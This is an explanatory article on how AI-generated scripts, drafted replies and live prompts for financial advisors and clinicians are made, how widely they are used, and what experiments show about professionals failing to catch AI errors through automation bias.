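# AI-generated scripts for human advisors and their effect on the advisor's judgment and duty

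## What is an AI-generated script for an advisor, and how is it made?

An AI-generated script is a set of words or talking points that software writes for a human advisor to say or send to a client. The advisor may be a financial planner, doctor, tutor or anyone else who gives advice for a living, and the client may be a patient or student. Brokerages and call centres gave their staff standard lines to read long before AI. Language models, the text-writing programs behind products such as ChatGPT, have made it easy to write a different script for every client and conversation, using the client's own records. The client still deals with a person who is answerable for the advice, unlike with chatbots or robo-advisors (services that invest a client's money by algorithm, with little or no human contact). But because software writes the words and sometimes chooses the subject, the practice raises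 questions about how much of the advisor's own judgment the advice still contains and whether the advisor still fulfils their duty to the client.

*AssetMark's Talk Tracks AI gives advisors a script for client calls* (Cohen, 2026) describes a simple example. AssetMark, a US firm, runs a platform on which financial advisors manage their clients' portfolios, and in August 2026 it was bringing a feature named Talk Tracks to its network of 11,000 advisors. For each portfolio, the software works out what drove return and risk compared with the portfolio's benchmark and targets, and scans news sources for relevant market events. If the account uses AssetMark's tax service, the software adds commentary on the tax savings. The advisor receives what Alex Pape, AssetMark's chief product and technology officer, called "literally a series of talking points that could constitute a script".

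Pape had in mind an unexpected call from a client with detailed questions about the portfolio. He said that advisors used to need 20 to 60 minutes to assemble the data for an answer, and that Talk Tracks supplies it at once. He also told Cohen that 70% of the advisors who tried the feature came back to it, and that traffic jumps on days when markets fall, because clients call or advisors want to call them. These figures come from the maker, and none measures whether the talking points are right. The jump in traffic does suggest a difficulty, since a falling market is probably when advisors most need a script and have the least time to check it. Talk Tracks was still optional in August, but Pape expected AssetMark to build it in for all advisors by the fall. He had no plans to offer it to clients.

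### Four forms

Scripts reach advisors at different moments, and the moment largely determines how much checking an advisor can do.

Before a conversation begins, some software gives the advisor a next best action, which is a ranked suggestion of which client to contact and what to propose. Morgan Stanley built an early system for this and called it Next Best Action. ThinkAdvisor (2017) described the bank's plan for algorithms to send its 16,000 advisors multiple-choice recommendations, prompted by market changes and events in clients' lives. The system first focused on personalised investment offers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pursuit of AI-Driven Wealth Management* reports that its purpose then widened because the bank's managers had concluded that advisors succeed mainly through frequent contact with clients. Jeff McMillan, then the bank's chief analytics officer, thought it was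 often enough for the system to remind clients that their advisor was looking out for them. At UBS, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now generate thousands of alerts a day for advisors, according to Almazora's *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026). A typical alert tells the advisor that a client's annuity, a contract that pays out an income, is about to mature and leave the client with money to reinvest.

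Talk Tracks is an example of talking points prepared before a meeting. Merrill, Bank of America's wealth management business, has a larger version called AI-Powered Meeting Journey. Bank of America (2026) announced its full rollout in March. According to Financial Planning's *Bank of America gives Merrill Lynch an AI makeover*, the software gathers the bank's records on a client, including past meeting notes, open tasks, finances and personal interests, and suggests talking points and next best actions. About 15,000 employees get it in the first phase. One Merrill advisor told the magazine that preparation now takes a few minutes instead of 45. The forms therefore overlap in practice, since the same screen may show an advisor whom to see and what to say.

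A drafted reply is a message that AI writes and the advisor can edit, send as is, or discard. Medicine has used drafted replies the longest. Epic, whose electronic health record system many American hospitals use, sells an assistant named Art. At Memorial Hermann, a hospital system in Houston, Art drafts a plain-language note to the patient while the clinician reviews a laboratory or imaging result, and the clinician then revises the note (Memorial Hermann, 2026). Epic says Art has helped write more than 55,000 messages there. Epic's software also drafts answers to patients' questions. BJC and WashU, a health system and a university in St. Louis, adopted that function to cope with more than 5 million patient messages a year, according to WashU IT. In finance, Morgan Stanley launched a similar tool, Debrief, in June 2024 (Morgan Stanley, 2024). With the client's consent, Debrief takes notes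 during a meeting and then drafts an email that the advisor can choose to edit and send.

A live prompt appears on the advisor's screen, unrequested, during a conversation with the client. Live prompts are common in customer service, where call-centre software transcribes the caller's words in real time and suggests replies to the agent. Merrill has a similar tool that advisors can use during a meeting, but they have to query it. Of the four forms, live prompts give the advisor the least time to check what they suggest, because the client is waiting for an answer.

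### From client record to finished script

Suppose a client has sold her house and deposited $300,000 in her investment account. Until recently, her advisor would have had to notice the deposit, think about it and write to her. AutoLab, a product that the Florida firm DeepVest released in November 2026, can handle the steps from the deposit to a draft email. Almazora's *Fintech bytes* (2026) describes these steps in some detail. Other firms' systems have different components but follow much the same process.

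A script starts with what the firm has on file about the client. AutoLab draws on the customer relationship record (the firm's store of contacts, notes and tasks), feeds from the custodian that holds the client's assets, the client's documents and market data. Increasingly, the file also includes conversations with the client. Debrief turns Zoom recordings into notes and enters them in the client's record at Salesforce, a maker of customer-record software. To do this, Morgan Stanley had to connect its internal systems to those of OpenAI, Salesforce and Zoom (Celent, 2025). The agents at UBS also collect material from meetings, accounts and emails. Advisors regard note-taking tools as office help, but the notes are also used to write later scripts. If a meeting summary contains a mistake and nobody corrects it, the mistake may appear in a script months later as a talking point.

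AutoLab starts work when it detects a preset condition, such as a new deposit, a market move, an item in the meeting notes or a portfolio that has drifted from its intended mix. Our client's $300,000 is enough to trigger it. Other triggers would surprise the clients who set them off. According to The Wealth Mosaic, Merrill's software flags payments to contractors or interior designers because they may mean that a renovation is coming and the advisor should raise the client's need for cash. When many clients set off triggers on the same morning, the software also has to rank them. An account in CIOReview describes Morgan Stanley's Next Best Action as a "task-ranking algorithm" that sets priorities for the advisor's day. A firm may base such a ranking on client benefit, sales or frequency of contact, and an advisor who sees only the finished list cannot easily tell which.

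A script also draws on the firm's own material. A language model by itself has no access to what a bank's strategists wrote this morning, so engineers use retrieval. The software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Morgan Stanley's Assistant, a chatbot that the bank fully rolled out to its advisors in September 2023, mainly works this way. At first it could answer about 7,000 questions. One of the bank's AI heads claims, in OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, that it can now answer any question from a body of 100,000 documents. The asset manager BlackRock applies a similar idea to portfolios. BlackRock's *Aladdin Wealth Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors* (2025) names three inputs for its Auto Commentary feature,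 which Morgan Stanley was the first to adopt: BlackRock's risk analytics, the market outlook of the advisor's firm, and the client's holdings and preferences. So two advisors with identical clients could receive different talking points because their firms disagree about interest rates.

Once the material is gathered, the model writes the script. In AutoLab, this is a brief that explains what triggered the workflow and what the system recommends, and it can include changes to the financial plan, an investment analysis and draft emails to the client. AutoLab leaves the financial calculations to what DeepVest calls deterministic engines, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same result from the same inputs, so the language model affects the sentences around the figures but not the figures themselves. A model can explain a wrong cause as smoothly as a right one, and Morgan Stanley warns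 in its small print of "inaccuracy, incompleteness, or embedded bias" and tells users always to verify the results.

Firms try to catch some of this before it reaches the advisor. Some approve the wording in advance. Aidentified, a Boston company that monitors lists of people for events such as a job change, has connected its data to FMG Suite's marketing software, which then sends a campaign the advisor has already chosen from approved content. Morgan Stanley tests the model. Its advisors and engineers graded the AI's summaries for accuracy and coherence before release, and the bank runs a fixed set of sample questions through the system every day to find weak spots and keep the answers compliant, according to OpenAI. But approved wording may suit clients in general and still be wrong for our client, who perhaps needs her $300,000 back in the spring to buy another house. The daily test only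 shows how the system performs on the sample questions, so somebody still has to read the email before it goes to her.

The advisor decides whether to use what the software produces. In AutoLab, the advisor can approve, edit, decline or reassign each item. DeepVest's chief executive, Toby Wade, describes reviewing and approving the recommended tasks as "the only job for the advisor", and he means it as a selling point. The effect of approval varies. At Morgan Stanley it sends an email, while at UBS the agents can execute trades and transfer money once the advisor has approved a transaction. In the Aidentified arrangement, the advisor picks a campaign in advance, and the software launches it automatically when the triggering event occurs. Talking points have no approval button. The advisor can say, rephrase or drop them, and only the two people on the call know what was said unless someone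 records it.

Finally, the software logs the choice. AutoLab records the conditions and decisions behind every action, so a supervisor can inspect them later. The system can also learn from the record. The Wealth Mosaic reports that a Merrill model that looks for tax savings learns from how advisors respond to it. This is sensible if the responses reflect judgment, but if advisors approve suggestions without reading them, a model that learns from approvals will count inattention as agreement and may offer more suggestions like them.

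### How common are scripts?

Most American financial advisors now use AI, but mostly for office work. The research firm Morningstar surveyed 501 of them in July and August 2026 and found that 80% used AI in some form, up from 67% a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *Advisor AI use hits 80%, but client time still falls short*). The most common uses were internal tasks such as meeting summaries and email drafts, at 43%, while 33% used AI for client messaging. In a representative sample of 549 US advisors surveyed in July by the fund company Vanguard, 38% drafted emails with AI, 35% did research with it and 27% took meeting notes (Rogers, 2026, *AI adoption may be rising, but advisors still 'scratching the surface'*). The brokerage Charles Schwab found that 63% of independent advisors used AI, again mostly for notes and emails, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial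 Advice*.

The categories in these surveys do not match the four forms of script. Client messaging and email drafts are closest to the drafted reply, which suggests that roughly a third of American advisors let AI write part of what their clients read. There is no comparable figure for talking points or next best actions. Morgan Stanley claims that 98% of its advisor teams have adopted the Assistant, but adoption can include uses that do not produce a script, such as looking up a tax rule. The balance may already differ in Britain, where Sanders (2026), in *Vanguard*, reported that over half of advisors use AI for non-administrative tasks, although that category includes research as well as anything said to a client.

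Scripts seem likely to spread, because advisors already use AI note-takers and face commercial pressure to serve more clients. *AI notetakers roll out new capabilities to defend through expansion* (Kitces and Henry-Moreland, 2026) calls note-takers arguably the fastest-growing new category of advisor software ever, and the companies that make them are adding functions. A note-taker that already has the transcript of the last meeting could readily write the opening of the next one. Pape expects the average advisor to handle many more clients over the next ten years and considers tools like Talk Tracks necessary for that. A Merrill executive told Financial Planning that the industry could be short of about 100,000 advisors within a decade. If they are right, advisors will spend at least some of the time a script saves on additional clients, and it would be unwise to assume that they will use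 it to check the script. Nearly half of Morningstar's respondents reported better efficiency from AI, but respondents still spent only 53% of their week on client-facing work, compared with the 63% they considered ideal.

Only 18% of the advisors in the Morningstar survey rated AI tools as highly reliable for investment recommendations or portfolio decisions, and 37% of those in Vanguard's survey named compliance and head-office hesitance as an obstacle to wider use. An advisor who doubts the tools' reliability can still read out AI-written commentary on a portfolio, because explaining a portfolio does not feel like choosing one. But the client may well decide whether to sell based on that explanation.

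In medicine, AI-drafted replies to patients can be widely available but little used. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, once said the company's reply-drafting function produced a million drafts a month across 150 health systems and medical groups, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*. That figure doesn't show how many drafts were sent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use.

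It is also doubtful that scripts save much time. Epic reports an average saving of nine seconds per test-result comment at Memorial Hermann when clinicians started from the draft. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to patient messages in primary care, comparing physicians who had access to drafts with others who did not yet have it or never got it. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, physicians with access spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. They kept the draft's pleasantries and made substantive edits to the rest. These results may not carry over to finance, where the model, the message and the client's expectations all differ, and where talking points need no typing. But they do indicate that reviewing a script properly takes time, which vendors' estimates of minutes saved tend to leave out.

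### What the advisor owes, and who stands behind the advisor

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, and it has two parts. The duty of care requires competent advice that has a reasonable basis and fits the client. If the woman with $300,000 plans to buy a house in the spring, an advisor who puts the money into shares because a brief recommended it has probably not given her advice that fits, even if the brief is well written. The duty of loyalty requires advisors to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the client's. If the advisor would earn more from one fund than from another, that conflict exists whether or not it is mentioned in the script.

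Andrew Lo, who directs the Laboratory for Financial Engineering at MIT, argues that AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisors and lacks only a fiduciary's duty to put clients first. In his view, that duty has "no teeth" without personal liability, and software cannot suffer consequences as a person can. His remarks, reported by IBTimes UK, concern chatbots that advise the public directly. Much of the case for scripts rests on the presence of a human advisor who can suffer such consequences. However, not everyone who gives financial advice is a fiduciary. In the United States, the legal obligations depend on whether the person is a registered investment adviser, a stockbroker or an insurance agent.

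An advisor usually works for a firm that gets its scripting software from a vendor. According to its small print, Morgan Stanley provides its tools through an arrangement with OpenAI, which it describes as "an unaffiliated third party", and employees who use the tools must follow the bank's own policies and procedures. Auto Commentary involves another company, BlackRock, whose software writes up Morgan Stanley's market outlook for the bank's advisors. AssetMark supplies both the script and the investment platform that the script describes. The client ordinarily hears only from her advisor and has no particular reason to think that the sentences came from anyone else.

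### Automation bias

Firms generally defend these systems by saying that a human stands between the AI and the client. Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management, for example, has promised that humans will provide oversight at all times and that AI agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. This oversight is only as effective as the human's checking, and people who work with automated aids do not always check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to miss what it omits, without checking it against other evidence.

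Over-reliance on the software produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong cue. Suppose Talk Tracks blames a poor quarter on a portfolio's bonds when most of the loss came from a single technology share. The advisor repeats this to the client, although the account statement open on the same screen shows otherwise. An error of omission is missing something because the software did not flag it. Compass, an AI assistant from the Philadelphia firm Asset-Map, lists gaps in a household's records, such as a missing beneficiary or power of attorney, and major risks with no documented plan. This is useful, because an advisor working alone would surely overlook some of them. But an advisor who comes to treat the list as complete may stop asking about things that no record contains, such as an impending divorce.

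If an advisor using software makes a mistake because they had no other evidence to consult, or because they misread the evidence they did consult, the mistake is not automation bias and would need a different remedy. Errors of omission are harder to detect afterwards than errors of commission, which leave a false statement that a client or supervisor may eventually find. The log lists only what the advisor did with items the software raised, so it doesn't show what the software left out.

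## Do advisors catch the errors in what the AI gives them?

Advisors often miss these errors. In experiments so far, professionals followed wrong advice from software between about a third and four-fifths of the time, depending on the task and their experience. Some would have made the same mistake without the software, but we can't tell how many from most of the experiments. Nearly all the participants were doctors, so the results apply better to medicine than to finance.

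A firm cannot use its own logs to measure how often advisors catch errors, because the logs record whether an advisor approved a script but not whether the script was right. Researchers therefore plant errors in the AI's output, or use questions with known answers, and count how many errors get through.

### Drafted replies

Biro and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the physicians worked at 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, another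 gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth told a parent about stomach viruses when the child showed textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and one physician caught all four. For each error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the draft unedited. These figures imply that at least four physicians per error edited the draft but left the mistake in, so a supervisor who treats an edit as proof of review would have counted them as careful.

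In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts contributed to the missed errors, because people pay less attention when most of what they check is fine. If so, better software would produce fewer errors, but each remaining error would be more likely to go unnoticed.

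A serious gap in the study is that no group of physicians answered the messages without AI, so it does not show how many of the misses were automation bias and how many were ordinary medical error. A tired physician working without a draft might also have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug. The draft more likely caused the outdated vaccine advice, but we cannot be sure of that either. The study was also a small simulation with only four errors to find. It does show that review by a qualified person, on its own, let most of these errors through. Firms rely on this kind of review when they say that a human checks every message.

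Clinicians seem more selective in daily practice. In the Dutch-language pilot described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft 58% of the time and kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those cases. One draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending in a stool sample. The clinician checked which test the patient was due to have, changed the wait to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A clinician who rewrites this much is less likely to pass on a mistake, but may still adopt the draft's idea along with its errors.

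The evidence for human review is better where the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who has just had the conversation can compare the note with their memory of it. Even then, omissions were harder to find than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to think of what is not on the page. In simulation, editing each draft note took four and a half minutes on average.

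The same difference probably holds in finance. An advisor who reads Morgan Stanley's AI-written summary of a meeting should notice if it gives the wrong retirement date, because they were at the meeting. An advisor who reads a talking point about why a portfolio lost money has no memory to compare it with. To check it, they would have to look up each holding's returns, which is the work the talking point was supposed to save.

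### Two measures of reliance

A good test has to measure how often advisors use the software's correct output as well as how often they miss its errors. An advisor who rejected everything the software wrote would never pass on one of its errors, but would also get nothing from it when it was right.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Their AI system, CORA, retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook and cites them with each answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its cited passages. Before keeping or changing their own answer, they judged whether each passage supported CORA's. This gave 736 decisions, each with the physician's answer before and after seeing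 CORA's.

Before seeing CORA's answers, the physicians were right in 521 decisions (70.8%). Afterward, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which brought the number of right answers to 608 (82.6%). Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. On these totals, CORA looks like a clear success, with nearly five answers corrected for every one spoiled.

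The physicians and CORA agreed on most decisions, so the totals do not show how well the physicians told good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which count only the cases where relying on the advice could change the result.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the advisor switched to the AI's answer when the advisor was wrong and the AI was right. The physicians switched in 110 of 171 such cases, or 64.3%. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the advisor kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The physicians did so in 31 of 48 such cases, or 64.6%.

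A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both measures. Someone who copied the AI every time would score 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians fell in between. Because they were selective, Chanda and colleagues do not think simple automation bias describes their behaviour. But when the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they still switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time.

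Only 17 of the 23 spoiled answers belong to the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In the other six, by the definitions above, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, so these look more like slips or second thoughts than deference. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first. All 110 corrections came from cases where CORA was right, so none of these 44 ended with the right answer. In this experiment, then, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion ended with the right answer only when they had it at first and kept it.

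#### The effect of citations

Firms often present citations as the safeguard against AI errors, since the advisor can check the source. Chanda and colleagues found that both measures differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
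| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but they almost always resisted wrong answers that had no such citation.

The physicians had reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting passage, against 65.8% where they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing, even though Chanda and colleagues had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. An advisor in an office would usually have to find those sentences alone.

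Scripts in finance use the same technique, since tools like Morgan Stanley's Assistant draw on the firm's own research. Suppose a talking point recommends longer-dated bonds to a client who needs her money in the spring, and links to the bank's outlook on interest rates. The outlook may be accurate and relevant, but it cannot show that the bonds suit her. An advisor who opens the link and sees a respectable document may still feel that they have checked the advice.

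The figures for wrong answers rest on 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, so the two clearly differ, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The questions for which a wrong answer could be plausibly supported may have been harder, with physicians less sure of their first choice. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement might come from thinking twice, although the 44 cases where both were wrong show little sign of that.

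The questions came from medical exams and had one correct option. Many questions in financial advice have several defensible answers, and an advisor may not learn for years whether their answer was good. With less to confirm their judgment, advisors are probably more likely to abandon a sound view when a script differs from it, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Live prompts

A physician can take as long as they like over a drafted reply or an exam question, but has to read a live prompt while the patient waits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested live prompts with 13 family physicians in Madrid. The physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to the conversation and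 displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. Physicians saw this display only in randomly selected consultations. At the end of each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

The prompts seem to have helped. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, physicians included the right diagnosis among those they submitted in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the physician's first choice alone, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. Assisted consultations took an average of 35 seconds (about 11%) longer.

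The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and in 29 of these (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched it. The assistant may have misled fewer than 57% of these physicians, because a case that misleads software may also mislead a physician working alone. If a patient's lupus looks like a virus, for example, the physician may diagnose a virus without being influenced by the assistant.

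Cusacovich and colleagues separated adopted errors from shared ones by also running the assistant during the unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden from the physician. The hidden suggestion was wrong in 47 of these 120 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it in 19 of those 47, or 40%. The physicians never saw these suggestions, so they must have made the same errors independently. Only agreement above this baseline in the assisted consultations can be attributed to showing the suggestions. After adjustment, physicians agreed with wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when they could see them and 38.8% when they could not, a difference of 17 percentage points.

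This difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points in the prompts' favour to 36.8 points against them, so physicians may have adopted none of the wrong prompts or a great many. The baseline finding is more secure. Physicians without prompts made the same mistake as the assistant in 40% of such cases, so on these estimates about 70% of the agreement with visible wrong suggestions would have occurred anyway. Biro and colleagues' study has no comparable baseline, and its figures may well include many errors of this kind.

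Part of the shared error may come from how these assistants work. The one in Madrid used only what was said in the conversation. A physician who suspects the wrong illness asks questions that fit that illness, and the answers may lead the assistant to the same conclusion. If this happens often, a live prompt is a weaker second opinion than its accuracy suggests, because it depends on evidence the advisor selected. Software that writes talking points from an advisor's meeting notes has the same weakness.

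The effect of the prompts also varied with the difficulty of the case. They raised accuracy by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by nearly 8 in the easiest quarter. Cusacovich and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because they defined a hard case as one that the unassisted physicians got wrong. A case those physicians got wrong through bad luck would therefore count as hard, and the AI would seem to have helped. Still, the result for easy cases is worth following up, because most conversations with clients are presumably not difficult.

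There are also reasons to discount the gain in accuracy. The authors list Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among their affiliations. Three judges graded the diagnoses without knowing which consultations were assisted, and the authors published their data and code, which leaves little room for bias in the scoring. But the comparison favored the assistant because the unassisted physicians could not consult guidelines, search the internet or ask a colleague, which they could do at work.

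A wrong live prompt may cause harm sooner in finance than in medicine. A physician who leaves a consultation with three possible diagnoses will usually order tests, which may reveal the error. If an advisor wrongly tells a client over the phone that her fund is in trouble, she can ask to sell it before the call ends.

### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tests whether physicians trained in AI are still misled by its errors. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. One group got the recommendations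 as ChatGPT wrote them, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians in the first group scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those in the second scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The gap in how often they ranked the right diagnosis first was about 18 points. No physician was required to look at the AI's recommendations, so those who followed the errors did so voluntarily.

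This trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from errors they had been taught to look for. It does not show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it and an untrained group might have done worse. No group worked without AI either, so the 14-point loss is the effect of wrong AI advice compared with ordinary AI advice, not with no AI advice. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests one possible remedy.

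Professional experience offers more protection, but less than one would like. The classic evidence predates the use of language models in the clinic. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They told them that an AI system had suggested a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

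When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3%, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong. A firm that compared its junior and senior advisors only while the software was working well could see little difference between them and conclude that it no longer needed the senior ones.

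In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but doubts that its numbers apply to practice. The experiment used no real AI system, the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. It shows that even experts are susceptible, but it doesn't measure how often they would be misled at work.

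Sánchez describes two other experiments. In one, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This is a clear error of omission, because the AI gave no false information. It failed to mark the cancers, and readers missed ones they could otherwise see. The test was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is a reason to worry about software that lists gaps in a client's financial records.

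In the other experiment, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Some automation bias may therefore be the ordinary tendency to take advice. A junior advisor who repeats a wrong talking point from Talk Tracks might also have repeated it if it had come from the firm's research department. The main difference is scale, since a research department does not write a separate note for every client every morning.

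### What is known about financial advisors

No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how many planted errors financial advisors catch in their scripts. Firms may have run such tests privately. The closest published work either involves consumers or does not plant errors.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) has people answer personal-finance questions before and after seeing an AI's advice, much as Chanda and colleagues did with physicians, but it does not test professional advisors. In *Credit where credit is due*, the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, tested whether people could spot errors in credit decisions made with an algorithm. The way a decision was explained significantly affected how well participants judged it, and the effect of an explanation depended on the type of error. This fits the finding on citations, since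 an explanation can help with one kind of mistake and not with another.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of professionals. It was run with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans to other people. The researchers trained a model on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and 27 experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each. For each loan, they rated the risk on a seven-step scale and recommended whether to invest, first alone and then with the model's risk rating. The bankers earned money for correct recommendations.

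The model moderately influenced the bankers. Their recommendations matched the model's 58.5% of the time before they saw its rating and about 70% afterwards. The resulting advice was about three percentage points less accurate than the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. So the bankers did not clearly worsen the model's advice, but there is no sign that they improved it.

Yang and colleagues list ten of the loans, with the bankers' most common final recommendation for each. The model was wrong about three of them. The bankers corrected one of these errors by recommending a €30,000 renovation loan to an engineer, who repaid it, after the model had advised against it. They repeated the other two errors and added one of their own by turning down a small loan that the model favoured and the borrower repaid. The model and the bankers were therefore each right about seven of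 the ten loans.

The bankers evidently did not always act on their doubts. One error they passed on involved a care worker who wanted €12,000 to pay off credit card debt. The model rated the risk as low, but the borrower defaulted. The bankers had rated the risk as high, two steps further up the scale, yet most often still recommended the investment.

Ten loans are too few to estimate a rate, and a loan that defaulted may have been a reasonable risk when the bank made the recommendation. The bankers also saw only a risk rating. A language model would add a fluent argument for the rating, and the results on citations suggest that this would make a wrong rating harder to reject. On the other hand, the bankers had no reason to hurry and were paid for accuracy, which should have made them more careful than an advisor with a client on the phone.

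How well results from medicine apply to finance may depend more on how hard the AI's output is to check than on the profession. Sánchez suggests that this difficulty could explain why AI does well in some medical tasks and badly in others. In a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. In that task, the AI marks a spot on an image, which the radiologist can then examine. But checking a diagnosis written in confident prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it directly.

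If the hypothesis is right, advisors should be reasonably good at catching errors in checkable facts. An advisor can confirm "Your annuity matures in March" in a few seconds. They should be worse at catching errors when a script explains why a portfolio fell or argues that a client should hold on to a fund. These parts of a script probably matter most to the client's decision.

Some errors show up only across many cases, so no single advisor can catch them. Epic, the health record company, sold a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. A next best action system has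 the same problem. An advisor can judge whether it makes sense to call Mrs Jones today, but cannot tell from their own list whether the system overlooks widows across the firm.

### How accuracy can rise while a dangerous error grows

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study finished with 82.6% of their answers right. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. These were the 171 where the physician was at first wrong and another 473 where the physician was also right. Physicians would thus have scored almost five points higher if they had copied every CORA answer. Sánchez reports a larger gap in a randomized trial of 50 physicians, who scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

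A manager who looked only at averages could fairly conclude from this that advisors should defer more, since ignoring good advice also hurts clients. In the CORA study, physicians passed up the right answer 61 times. But if they had copied every answer from CORA, they would have lost all 48 of the right answers they had where CORA was wrong, instead of 17.

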